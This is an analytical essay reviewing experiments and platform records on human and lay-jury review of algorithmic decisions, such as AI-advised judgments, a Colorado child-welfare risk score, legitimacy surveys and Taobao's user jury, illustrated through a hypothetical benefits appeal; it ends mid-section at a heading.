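Instead of having a caseworker discuss a case with another person, an agency could show the caseworker that person's written opinion. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested this in three online experiments with 428, 516 and 336 people. Participants decided whether a film review was positive or negative with the help of an AI model's prediction. Some also saw another online worker's opinion.

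When the second opinion always appeared, people accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers, so overall accuracy did not reliably change. People took longer in the first experiment, and they became more confident when they were right. Second opinions made people rely less on the AI, whereas discussion in Chiang and colleagues' groups made them rely on it more, and neither clearly improved accuracy.

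The main problem was that second opinions often contradicted the AI when it was right. In the third experiment, participants could choose when to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. The evidence for this result is weaker than for the others because participants chose whether to ask, although Lu and colleagues compared those who did with similar participants in the control group.

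Attributing the second opinion to a person rather than to another AI made no difference. This is a reason not to expect a panel to work better just because its members are human. But the task gave a human adviser no special advantage, since every reader of a film review has the same text, whereas a claimant advising Ruth's caseworker might know things the caseworker doesn't.

Adding more advisers can create pressure to agree. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people judged something they could plainly see, but on average they gave the wrong answer in 37 per cent of trials when everyone else in the room had given it. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) looked for similar pressure from AI advisers. They had 348 people predict incomes, reoffending or the results of speed dates, first alone and then with advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was right 70 per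 cent of the time.

People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. If the advisers' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 78 per cent of the time with three advisers and 84 per cent with five. But the advisers had all learned from the same 500 cases, and participants could follow or ignore them. When nearly all the advisers agreed, people followed them too readily. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to agree, while wide disagreement confused people.

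If human panels work in the same way, one member who notices Ruth's old register entry could be useful even without immediately persuading the others. The agency would then want to record the dissent and the reason for it, and pass both on, since a four-to-one verdict alone would leave out the reason. But Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers were programs on a screen, so they didn't face the pressure that a person faces when dissenting in a room full of other people.

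Another approach is to warn reviewers that the software may be biased. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 lay people to grant or refuse parole. Each decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers had simulated the recommendations so that exactly half were right.

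Participants were right about 60 per cent of the time in all three conditions. They agreed with 59 per cent of the recommendations without the chart and 57 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This makes sense, because a general warning about the AI does not show which recommendations are wrong. Daish and colleagues also report that people who saw the chart were right in an average of 63 per cent of their parole refusals, compared with 45 per cent when they decided alone. The 45 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with an overall accuracy of 60 per cent on evenly balanced cases. It may come from averaging in people who refused parole only once or twice.

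Their main claim is that the charts made decisions fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and on white candidates fell from 27 points when participants worked alone to 17 with the AI and 11 with the chart. But the number of cases also rose, from 8 to 16 to 32, and smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance. Participants with no racial bias who were right 60 per cent of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation they ran beforehand that the unequal numbers of cases did not matter, but judging by these figures, this difference could explain most or all of the improvement.

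### Social workers in Colorado

The strongest experiment on teams, Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2026), studied decisions about reports of child abuse and neglect in a large Colorado county. The decision-makers were all professionals. On weekday mornings, teams of about five social workers, each led by at least one supervisor, reviewed the new reports and decided which families an investigator should visit. They discussed each report until they agreed, and chose to investigate about 30 per cent.

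Software gave each child a score from 1 to 20, based on the probability that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. It used records of the family's past contact with the authorities, but not the new allegation. One member of the team read the allegation aloud before anyone looked up the score. The team could then decide how much weight, if any, to give the score.

Grimon and Mills randomised access to the score by household. The team could see the score for roughly half the families, and the screen showed no score for the rest. A family stayed in the same condition if someone reported it again. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. When a score was available, the team mentioned it in their notes in at least 73 per cent of cases.

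The researchers used hospital records from the whole state to find out whether the decisions were better. They built an index of harm from six types of visit that can indicate maltreatment, including injuries, emergencies and exposure to drugs. Access to the score reduced this index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 per cent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children (p = 0.07). The share of children with the most extreme levels of harm fell from 1.5 to 0.6 per cent.

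The evidence for a benefit is good but not overwhelming. The main result is only just statistically significant, and the researchers preregistered the six types of visit but not the index or the analysis of extreme cases. All six types of visit became less common, which is reassuring. Families whose scores were hidden by a technical fault had about the same outcomes as the control group.

The teams achieved this without investigating more families or choosing more children with high scores. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. The children they decided not to investigate suffered less harm afterwards than such children in the control group, and investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, up from 6 per cent. Teams that could see a score mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often in their notes. Almost all the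 benefit came in complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes. Grimon and Mills think that the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on the new allegation.

Chiang and colleagues' groups behaved very differently. The social workers had training and knew what the score measured. They also had information that the software lacked, whereas the online groups had little more than the facts behind the COMPAS prediction. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered most, but the social workers' extra information is a plausible explanation and fits the earlier calculation about reviewers with separate information. Scores do not help every professional, however. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a randomised trial in which a risk score did not make a judge's bail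 decisions more accurate.

Without the score, teams investigated Black children with low risk scores at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children with similar scores. With the score, the gap almost disappeared. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and as few as 23 in some of the groups compared, so the true size of the change is very uncertain.

The law did not allow software to decide alone, so the trial had no such condition. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the software. Children did slightly better under teams that had the score than under the software alone, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The estimate suggests that the software alone would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families, without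 a matching reduction in harm.

The trial cannot show whether a peer panel of five decides better than one person, because every case went to a team. Most teams had between four and six members. The score appeared to help larger teams more, but the difference could be due to chance. Some gaps between demographic groups narrowed more when larger teams used the score. However, the county had not assigned team sizes at random, so larger teams may also have differed in experience or in the cases they received.

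Grimon and Mills therefore provide good evidence that a score can help a team of professionals. They did not test whether adding a team improves a score, or whether lay people could do the same work. The teams were also making a first decision about a family, whereas Ruth's panel would review one the agency had already made.

### From case summaries to real appeals

The lay experiments left out the main thing a hearing can add, which is the chance to check the record by questioning the person it describes. Participants received a fixed summary, so they could only second-guess the software's forecast. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how often lay reviewers would discover a false entry at a hearing.

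Meeting the affected person could also make reviewers less accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that laboratory summaries contain only relevant and consistent facts, while real judges also deal with police reports, victims' statements and a defendant's demeanour. They cite evidence that judges give too much weight to whatever stands out. Lay people might do the same. A claimant who tells a false story well could win an appeal she should lose, and Ruth could lose hers because she seems nervous. So the experiments may underestimate what lay reviewers can find out and overestimate how well they judge what they hear.

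The participants were not much like panel members either. Chiang and colleagues paid them a dollar for the main task and 40 cents for each correct answer, and nobody went to prison or lost a home because of a mistake. Panel members who know that a family's rent depends on their decision might read more carefully. None of the lay experiments recruited people because they had once been in the defendant's position, and Lu and colleagues use "peers" to mean other online workers. The experiments therefore study lay reviewers and do not test whether peers have useful knowledge of their own.

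Reoffending is also an awkward test of accuracy, because the records show only arrests and convictions, and some people who commit another crime are never caught. A defendant from a heavily policed district is more likely to count as a reoffender than someone who behaves the same way elsewhere. Benefit appeals would be easier to score in this respect, because an investigator can often establish what happened. A tenancy agreement shows where Ruth's former partner was living in July, and hospital records show when her brother had his operation.

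A direct test could use appeals of this kind. Researchers would withhold the investigator's findings and assign each case at random to an official, five claimants or five residents. Reviewers could question the claimant in a random half of the cases and would have only the file in the other half. The researchers could compare correction rates and false overturns for each type of reviewer. They would need about 350 wrong decisions per type to distinguish a correction rate of 70 per cent from one of 60 per cent by the usual statistical standards. If 40 per cent of appealed decisions are wrong, they would need nearly 900 appeals per type, and more if they also wanted to measure precisely how much the questioning helped.

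## Experiments and surveys on legitimacy

A panel of claimants could correct more mistakes than officials do and still fail if nobody accepted its rulings. A claimant might reject a ruling against her, and taxpayers might suspect the panel of favoring other claimants. Researchers measure perceived legitimacy by asking people how fair or trustworthy they find a decision-maker. Most of their studies use hypothetical decisions that don't affect the participants, and most use American participants.

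### Four ways to moderate Facebook

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) compared four ways of identifying and removing posts that break a platform's rules: paid contractors, algorithms, panels of experts, and "digital juries" of ordinary users. They recruited 93 American Facebook users through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw one decision from each process, with only a short description of who had made it.

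The researchers collected 58 real posts that might count as hate speech, misinformation or incitement to violence. They asked 56 other people about them and chose nine that had divided opinion. For each decision in the main survey, the researchers randomly chose which post the participant saw and whether it had stayed up or come down. No contractor, algorithm, panel or jury had made these decisions, but the participants learned this only at the end.

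After each decision, participants rated five statements from 1 to 5: that they were satisfied with how the process had handled the post, that the process could be trusted, that it could be fair and impartial, that Facebook should keep using it, and that it should have the authority to decide. Pan and colleagues summed the ratings into a score from 5 to 25.

The researchers had predicted that the jury would score highest, because it is independent of the company and represents the company's users. Instead, the expert panel scored 1.7 points higher than the jury and 1.8 points higher than the algorithm. It also scored 1.0 point higher than the contractors, but that difference could be due to chance, as could all the differences among the jury, the algorithm and the contractors. Participants also named the processes they found most and least trustworthy and impartial, and a few named more than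 one.

| | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

The most common worry about juries, which 30 per cent of participants mentioned, was that jurors would impose their own views. Another 26 per cent thought that nobody would vet the jurors properly. One participant complained that jurors "could be just about anybody", and another said that users who liked the author of a post could not judge it impartially. A younger participant expected the jurors to be middle-aged. Some participants also distrusted juries in real courts.

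Participants rarely gave the arguments that theorists make for juries. Of the 16 people who considered the jury the most impartial process, only one mentioned its independence from the company, while seven said that having several members reduces bias. Among all participants, 42 per cent thought that groups could be more trustworthy or impartial than one moderator, but this reasoning also applies to expert panels. A benefits agency that set up a panel of five claimants might therefore get some credit for using a group, but would still have to explain how it chose the members.

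Pan and colleagues suggest adding an expert to each jury, screening jurors for a diversity of views, and publishing their deliberations. Publishing the deliberations would be difficult in Ruth's case because of her bank records. Screening would answer the complaint about vetting, but if the agency did the screening, people could reasonably ask whether it was choosing claimants who agreed with it.

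Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered much more than who made it. Going from strong disagreement to strong agreement with the outcome raised the score by about 7.4 points, four times the expert panel's lead over the algorithm. If this also applies to benefits, a panel that waived Ruth's €310 would gain support mainly among people who would have waived it themselves.

The sample was small, and its members were better educated and more often white than Facebook's American users. Pan and colleagues also chose posts that people disagreed about, which probably made agreement matter more than it would in routine cases. The participants were bystanders, so their answers are better evidence of what Ruth's neighbours might think of a panel than of what Ruth would think.

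### Serving on a jury and reading about one

In 2020 Jenny Fan and Amy Zhang, who later worked on Pan and colleagues' study, ran two kinds of online jury and asked the jurors what they thought of them. In one, the jurors voted without knowing how the others had voted, and in the other they discussed the case first. The jurors thought these procedures were fairer than platforms' usual methods, but disagreed about whether a jury's verdict should be binding or only advisory.

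The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Fan and Zhang compared juries with ordinary moderation, not with an expert panel, so their jurors might have preferred experts too. But Pan and colleagues' readers did not rate juries higher than contractors or algorithms, so serving on a jury may well improve people's opinion of juries. Someone who has discussed a post with other jurors has some idea of whether they were careful, while a reader has to guess what strangers would do.

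People may also like a jury because it gives them a say, whether or not it decides well. Serving on one can reveal faults that someone who only reads about it would not think of. In the group experiment with COMPAS predictions, for example, participants saw their own groups settle disagreements by following the prediction. A better test would randomly assign people to serve on a jury, watch one or read about one, and then ask all of them about the same verdicts.

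Even if serving on a jury makes people trust juries more, few people would serve on these panels. A town of 50,000 adults that held 40 panels of five each year would need 200 members, or 0.4 per cent of its adults. Everyone else would learn about the panels from a letter, a neighbour or the news. Neither study included people whose own posts were at stake, the group most like Ruth.

### Juries that software simulates

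Platforms decide far too many cases for human juries to hear them all, so some researchers have tried to simulate jurors. Companies usually train moderation software on comments that paid annotators have labelled as acceptable or toxic. When annotators disagree, the software learns the majority's answer. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, object that this hides real disagreements between groups. In one such task, on average, more than a third of annotators disagreed with any given label of "toxic".

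Suppose 100 people label a comment about mothers on benefits, and ten of them are mothers on benefits. Nine of those ten call the comment abusive, but only 35 of the other 90 do. That makes 44 out of 100, so software trained on the majority's label learns that the comment is acceptable. If a jury of twelve included six such mothers, and each group voted in the same proportions as before, on average 64 per cent of the jury would call the comment abusive.

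Jury learning lets whoever runs the software choose who fills those seats. It works in four steps:

1. A model learns how each annotator rates comments, in much the same way as a film service learns each customer's taste.
2. The operator sets the composition of the jury, for example six men and six women, divided evenly among four ethnic groups.
3. The program draws annotators who fit these seats, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the predictions.
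4. It repeats the draw many times and takes the middle value of the averages as the verdict.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for toxic comments. Compared with the annotators in a large existing dataset, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. These juries changed the software's decision on 14 per cent of comments. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a conventional model that predicts one rating for everyone.

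The 14 per cent figure shows that the choice of jurors affects decisions. The experiment did not test whether the new decisions were better or whether users would accept them more readily. Moderators chose the juries, and other users might have chosen differently.

Simulated jurors do not take part in a decision as human jurors do. The annotators labelled some comments in the past and may not know that a program now predicts their votes on others. They can't hear new evidence, change their minds after a discussion or refuse to serve. If Ruth's agency simulated a panel of claimants, none of them could ask her who was living in her flat. The simulation would repeat what claimants had said about earlier files, and could repeat their mistakes if those files contained the same kind of outdated entry.

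The operator also has more control over a simulated jury than a court has over a real one. The program can find the smallest change in composition that would reverse a verdict. This helps an auditor check whether a decision depends on one or two seats, but a dishonest operator could use it to choose which seats to change. A better use of the simulation might be to predict which cases would divide a panel and send those to real people.

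### A hearing before an AI judge

People might care less about who reviews their case than about whether they can explain themselves. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) separated the two in an experiment with 1,710 Americans in September 2020. Participants read about a man who asked for a refund on a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He always lost. The experiment randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether he got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning behind the decision.

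Participants rated the procedure 0.47 points less fair on a scale from 1 to 7 when an algorithm decided. A hearing raised the rating by 0.30 points, and reasoning that people could follow raised it by 0.31. None of these effects clearly differed between the three kinds of case, even though sentencing for manslaughter, unlike a case about a smudge on a camera lens, calls for moral judgment.

Chen and colleagues repeated the bail case with 5,086 people in March 2021. This time the algorithm scored 0.58 points lower than a human judge, while a hearing added 0.29 points and clear reasoning added 0.30. By these estimates, an algorithm with both would score about 4.4, the same as a human judge with neither, and a human judge with both would score about 5.1.

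People therefore saw some point in a hearing before a machine. In the camera case, for example, at the algorithm's hearing John spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words so that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. The hearing may have helped the algorithm slightly less than it helped the human judge, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

The researchers then estimated what explained the algorithm's disadvantage in the bail case. The belief that the algorithm was less accurate accounted for 29 per cent, and the belief that it considered fewer of the relevant facts accounted for 27 per cent. Doubts about whether it understood John's perspective accounted for another 12 per cent, and doubts about whether he felt he had a proper chance to speak for only 2 per cent. These figures depend on the untestable assumption that nothing else influenced both people's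 beliefs about the judge and their fairness ratings. Still, they suggest that participants thought of human judges more as careful fact-finders than as sympathetic listeners.

This result is encouraging for hearings but provides little evidence about peers, because the human in every version of the experiment was a judge or an arbitrator. We can't infer from it whether participants would have preferred a panel of former defendants. A peer panel should at least let the affected person speak to it and understand its reasons.

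### How much the human has to do

In practice a human often works with software, as Ruth's caseworker did. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) tested four arrangements on 1,598 Americans. Each person read about one arrangement in three settings: sending police to areas with a high risk of violent crime, admitting pupils to a school, and assigning refugees to places where they were likely to find work. Participants did not learn the result of any decision. They rated the fairness of the procedure and the accuracy of the estimate behind it on a scale from 1 to 7.

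| Who decides | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human who sees the algorithm's estimate and always makes a separate assessment | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human who usually relies on the algorithm and only sometimes makes a separate assessment | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People preferred the human who used the algorithm and also assessed every case, partly because they expected this combination to be more accurate. They rated the algorithm alone as the least fair, but all four arrangements scored above the midpoint of the scale.

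The third arrangement is closest to Ruth's. It scored about as high as a human working alone, and the small difference could be due to chance. Yet after *SCHUFA* the law may treat this arrangement as automated, so an agency cannot use these ratings to show that its caseworkers' review is adequate.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach disagree with Chen and colleagues about why people dislike decisions by machines alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants thought the algorithm was about as accurate as the human but still rated it less fair, so expected mistakes can't explain the gap. The settings may account for some of this disagreement. Chen and colleagues described one man's bail case, whereas Hermstrüwer and Langenbach described policies that would apply to many people. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also did not ask participants whether the decision-maker had considered all the relevant facts.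 Views on that question explained much of the gap in the bail case.

The earlier research that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review is also mixed. Marcinkowski and colleagues found that students considered an algorithm fairer than a human committee for university admissions. Nagtegaal found that public employees preferred algorithms for simple tasks and humans for complex ones.

In a study by Miller and Keiser that bears more directly on peers, Black participants preferred automated cameras to police officers for enforcing traffic laws after seeing a picture that suggested Black citizens were under-represented in the local force. A general preference for human reviewers may therefore depend on which humans people have in mind. Ruth might prefer software to an official who seems to despise people on benefits, and she might prefer a panel of claimants to both. But Miller and Keiser compared only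 cameras and police officers, so an experiment on benefits would have to include the panel as well.

### Asking for an exception

People sometimes accept that a decision is correct under the rules and still want someone to change it. Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) call the ability to ask for such a change "negotiability" in *A cold, technical decision-maker*. They came across the idea in five three-hour workshops in late 2019, with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. The groups discussed software for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and identifying suspects.

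Negotiability lets people ask a decision-maker to consider something that its standards leave out. It differs from two better-known safeguards, contestation and recourse. People who contest a decision argue that it is wrong by the decision-maker's own standards, while people who seek recourse ask for a correction to their data or for advice on how to meet those standards next time. If Ruth sends in her former partner's new tenancy agreement, she is contesting the flag. If she admits that she should have reported her brother's stay and asks the agency to waive the €310 because the hospital gave her one day's notice, she is negotiating.

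One British participant, who worked in social housing, was happy to let a chatbot explain how to pay rent but thought a human should always deal with a tenant who says they can't pay and starts to explain why. Another wanted to be able to tell an employer that they lacked some of the qualifications but would learn quickly if given a month's trial. Americans mentioned a family facing huge medical bills after a child falls out of a tree.

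All these people wanted the decision-maker to look at particulars that the rule omits, as concrete justice requires. Other examples of negotiability are harder to defend on that ground. One American spoke warmly of a banker in the Old West who would lend money because he knew the customer's family. Two others noted that a credit card company could give different answers to someone who rang at eleven o'clock and again at one. Negotiation in these cases favours people with the right relatives or the time to keep ringing. Woodruff and colleagues recognise this problem and point out that organisations often automate to remove such inconsistency.

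One test for separating the two kinds of example is whether a stranger with the same facts could use the same argument. Any claimant whose relative came home from hospital at a day's notice could use Ruth's argument, but not the fact that a panel member went to school with her sister. A peer panel could allow the first kind of argument and exclude the second by making members withdraw from cases involving people they know and recording the reason for every waiver.

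People may also prefer human reviewers for more self-interested reasons. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) proposed that people want humans to review algorithmic decisions because humans seem easier to influence, which improves the chance of a favourable result. In an online study, they found that people who want more control over their lives in general prefer human review more strongly.

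A few of Woodruff and colleagues' participants reasoned similarly when they preferred a less accurate system. They thought its decisions would be easier to overturn if everyone knew that the software was often wrong. This makes sense for a person who expects to appeal, but the inaccuracy would also cause more wrong decisions, including for people who never appeal.

If Lyons and colleagues are right, some support for human review comes from people who hope for a better result than the rules would give them. They might welcome a peer panel because they expect leniency, then turn against it after it refuses a few claims. But wanting to influence a reviewer is reasonable when the file is wrong, since Ruth can hardly correct the register without influencing someone.

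### Whether the older results still hold

Nearly all these data were collected before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Few people had talked to a capable AI system by then, so many participants had to imagine one. A German workshop participant expected software to check whether an applicant had a degree and spoke foreign languages, and to miss everything else. That was a fair description of many screening programs in 2019, but not of current models.

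In 2022, Chen and colleagues cited reading programs whose accuracy fell from more than 75 per cent to 7 per cent when someone added ungrammatical distractions to a text. People who use AI every day now have better reasons to believe that it can follow an argument than people did then.

The gap in perceived fairness between humans and machines is therefore the result most likely to have changed. If it came mostly from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness, as Chen and colleagues estimated, good experiences with AI should have narrowed it. If Hermstrüwer and Langenbach are right that people dislike fully automated decisions for other reasons, better software will make less difference. People who use AI daily also see its mistakes, and Pan and colleagues warned that users who learn what algorithms can do may become more sceptical.

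The control that Lyons and colleagues describe could now lead people to prefer either AI or human reviewers. People who have talked a chatbot into changing its answer may think AI is easier to persuade than a human reviewer, while those whose bank's chatbot keeps repeating the same refusal will want a human even more.

The findings on hearings and explanations are probably more reliable, because they agree with decades of research on human courts and with newer work on AI. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) examined loan applications and the detection of illegal holiday rentals, and found that explanations and a way to appeal both made algorithmic decisions seem fairer. One experiment found no clear benefit from human oversight, but a later study, also reported in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic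 Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), found that human intervention made decisions seem fairer. The effect depended partly on who the human decision-maker was.

Yurrita Semperena also interviewed people about how they would challenge a decision, and found that they did not see it as something to do alone. Their ability to object depended on their dealings with officials and other people, and social support was one of the main themes. This suggests that peers could also help people prepare their objections. A fellow claimant who helped Ruth write hers within the month might do more for her than one who sat on the panel, and would not need authority to decide the case.

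These newer studies use different cases and questions from the older ones, so they don't repeat them. The most useful repeat would give Pan and colleagues' survey to a larger group of current AI users and add a fifth process, a jury of people who have been in the affected person's position. This could show whether people still prefer experts when the jurors aren't "just about anybody".

### Acceptance and the right to decide

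Pan and colleagues' participants rated the legitimacy of an expert panel that did not exist. The survey is just as useful as a measure of attitudes, but it shows how little perceived legitimacy can depend on whether a body actually has the right to decide.

A real body can also have public approval without a good claim to decide, or the reverse. If three popular professors heard Ruth's appeal and waived her €310 without legal power to do so, most of the town might still approve. A panel of claimants that the legislature had given this power would have a good claim to decide, even if a survey found that most residents distrusted it.

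Meta's Oversight Board reviews some of the company's moderation decisions and publishes its reasons. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues that good procedures can justify how the board uses its power, but they cannot explain why a private company and the board it created should have so much power over public debate. A jury of users would have the same problem if the company chose the jurors, wrote the rules they applied and could abolish the jury at any time.

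Hearings can also make a procedure seem more legitimate without improving its decisions. John Smith lost in every version of Chen and colleagues' experiments, yet people thought the procedure fairer when he had been heard. An agency could exploit this by giving every claimant a friendly hearing and instructing its reviewers never to change a decision. Its fairness ratings might rise for a while, but Ruth would still not get her payment back. To detect this, an auditor would need to compare the survey results with how often hearings changed a decision, and check whether those changes were right.

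## Records of user juries on online platforms

Some online platforms have let users decide one another's cases for years, with real money and accounts at stake. Two have left especially useful records: Taobao, a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba, and Counter-Strike, a shooting game from the American company Valve. Taobao's jurors mostly settled disputes between buyers and sellers and did not review decisions by software. Counter-Strike's jurors judged players whom software had flagged, but they did so before Valve punished anyone, so their role was closer to Ruth's caseworker's than to an appeal panel's.

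### How Taobao's jury decided a case

eBay began trying a user jury in India in 2008, but only invited users could serve. Lin (2025), in *Self-Regulatory ODR in China's e-Commerce Market*, reports that some complaints failed because too few jurors voted, and eBay ended the experiment in 2011. Taobao set up its Public Jury in 2012. Users could volunteer if they had been registered for at least a year, had a good credit history on the site, and passed an exam on the type of case. By the end of 2018, more than 1.7 million people had voted.

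A dispute over a coat that didn't match its photographs, for example, went through these steps:

1. The buyer asked for a refund, the seller refused, and the buyer took the dispute to Taobao and chose between its customer service and the jury.
2. Both sides submitted evidence, such as photographs, delivery receipts and their chat history. Taobao hid their names and addresses.
3. Taobao put the case into a random pack with others and sent the pack to a random selection of jurors, each of whom saw the cases in a different order.
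4. Each juror voted for the buyer or the seller without talking to anyone and without seeing the count.
5. The first side to reach the required number of votes won. When the rule was 7 votes, between 7 and 13 people voted, and when it was 16, between 16 and 31 did.
6. If the buyer won, Taobao froze the payment or took the money from a deposit that the seller had lodged with the site.

Taobao gave jurors cases in random packs, which made it hard for people to arrange to vote on a friend's case. Jurors could skip cases, but Taobao suspended the accounts of those who kept doing so. They earned points towards a higher rank rather than money. They got the same number of points whether or not they voted with the majority, so they had no reason to guess what other jurors would think.

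Liu's *You Be the Judge*, an excerpt from a book on Chinese e-commerce, says that the loser could ask Taobao's staff to review the case. Of more than 600,000 disputes that researchers later examined, Taobao had marked fewer than 100 as appealed. Many of the sums were probably too small to be worth appealing over, so the low number doesn't show that losers were satisfied. Lin also describes the verdicts as final under rules that Taobao published in 2014, so some losers may have believed that they could not appeal.

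Some of the work of Taobao's user jury was closer to Ruth's case, because sellers could ask the jury to overturn penalties that Taobao itself had imposed on them for breaking its rules. Taobao also put general questions to much larger panels of 800 to 1,000 jurors. One panel voted to remove a legally registered Chinese brand of baby bottle because its name closely resembled that of a well-known Japanese brand. Liu adds that in 2013 alone, jurors' feedback led Taobao to adjust more than 140 of its policies. Taobao evidently read what the jurors wrote and changed its rules for everyone, whereas the department behind Robodebt failed to do this with its tribunal's rulings.

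### Who cast the votes

The best evidence comes from *Crowd-Judging on Two-Sided Platforms* (Kwan, Yang and Zhang, 2024), which uses Taobao's own records. They cover more than 630,000 disputes between buyers and sellers from June 2016 to February 2018 (the detailed tables count 618,329), in which about 155,000 jurors cast 6.2 million votes. The records do not include sellers' appeals against penalties.

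The median case took 73 minutes from submission to verdict, whereas customer service usually took three or four days. In an appendix, Kwan and colleagues report a median of 40 minutes when 7 votes were enough and about 22 hours when a side needed 16. The larger panel explains only part of the difference, because the typical case under the 16-vote rule waited 13 hours for its first vote. Even 22 hours would have been quick enough to save Ruth's August rent, but Taobao gave cases that depended on sensitive information to its employees, so her bank records would have gone to an employee.

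The most active 10 per cent of Taobao's jurors cast more than 90 per cent of the votes, and the most active 1 per cent cast more than 70 per cent. The median juror decided three cases in the twenty months, but the median vote came from someone who had already judged more than 10,000. These very active jurors had no professional training, so they count as lay reviewers, but few caseworkers have seen as many files. Taobao's record therefore reflects the decisions of very experienced volunteers much more than those of ordinary users who served once or twice.

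### Measuring in-group bias

About four in five jurors were registered as buyers, and sellers complained that buyers outvoted them. Sellers did lose more often, with about 41 per cent of the votes in the average case, but this is weak evidence of bias because buyers may have had the better argument more often. A Taobao employee quoted in *How Taobao Is Crowdsourcing Justice in Online Shopping Disputes*, an article on Alibaba's news site Alizila, thought buyers got more votes because people who complain almost always have a reason.

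Kwan and colleagues had no independent record of who deserved to win, so they could not measure accuracy. They could measure in-group bias, the tendency to favour the party who belongs to one's own group, by comparing how buyers and sellers voted on the same case. Leaving out some details, their equation was

*v* = *β* · *s* + *δ* + other terms

where *v* is 100 if a juror votes for the seller and 0 otherwise, and *s* is 1 if the juror is a seller and 0 if the juror is a buyer. The term *δ* is a case fixed effect, a separate number for each case that absorbs everything about the case itself, including how strong the seller's evidence was. The other terms allow for such things as the juror's age, gender and experience. What remains, *β*, is the gap between seller jurors and buyer jurors who judged the same dispute.

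An invented example shows why the fixed effect matters. Suppose that 80 per cent of buyer jurors and 84 per cent of seller jurors vote for the seller when the seller's case is strong, and that 10 and 14 per cent do when it is weak, so the real gap is 4 points in both kinds of case. Suppose also that three-quarters of the cases seller jurors judged were strong, compared with one-quarter of the cases buyer jurors judged. A simple comparison of the two groups would then show a gap of 39 points, while comparing jurors within each case would show the real gap of 4.

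Taobao's random allocation had already removed most of this problem. Seller jurors were more likely than buyer jurors to vote for the seller, by 4.7 percentage points without case fixed effects and 4.1 with them. Just under 40 per cent of all votes went to sellers, so the relative difference was about 10 per cent. The method cannot show which group was biased, because a neutral juror might have voted like the buyers, like the sellers, or somewhere in between.

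Bias was greater in close cases. The gap among later jurors was about a third larger when the first three jurors had split two to one than when they had agreed. One would expect this if jurors fall back on their own experience when the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

Bias also grew when jurors saw their own side lose. When jurors next visited, Taobao showed them how their earlier cases had ended. For example, a buyer might have voted for the seller in four cases out of ten and then learned that the majority had done so in six. After a difference of that size, the gap between buyer and seller jurors was about six points wider. An agency that wants panel members to learn from feedback should therefore be careful about showing them how other panels voted. Telling them what investigators later found seems safer, though a claimant who repeatedly reads that claimants were in the wrong might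 react the same way.

### Experience and the size of the gap

The gap was 23 percentage points among jurors with no experience and just over 1 point at what Kwan and colleagues call the median level of experience. They took that median across votes, so it describes people who had judged more than 10,000 cases. The median juror had about 140 experience points, equivalent to about 14 disputes. By the same formula, the gap at that level would be about 14 percentage points.

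To test whether experience was the cause, or whether people who joined to take revenge on sellers had simply left sooner, Kwan and colleagues followed the same jurors over time. They found that the gap narrowed as individuals judged more cases, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the overall pattern. In the months with the 7-vote rule, which supplied most of the data, the result was statistically significant for jurors who had been active on at least 100 days, but not for all jurors together.

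For a benefits agency, the figure for beginners matters more than the overall average, because no claimant will hear thousands of appeals. Suppose a new panel member drawn from the general public would waive a debt like Ruth's 40 per cent of the time, and a new member who is a claimant 63 per cent of the time, a gap as large as that among Taobao's beginners. A panel of five members of the public would then waive the debt in 32 per cent of cases and a panel of five claimants in 73 per cent, because majority voting widens the gap between the groups. A panel of three members of the public and two claimants would waive it in 48 per cent. Nobody has measured whether claimants are more or less partisan about public money than shoppers are about refunds.

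### Simulating other ways to run the jury

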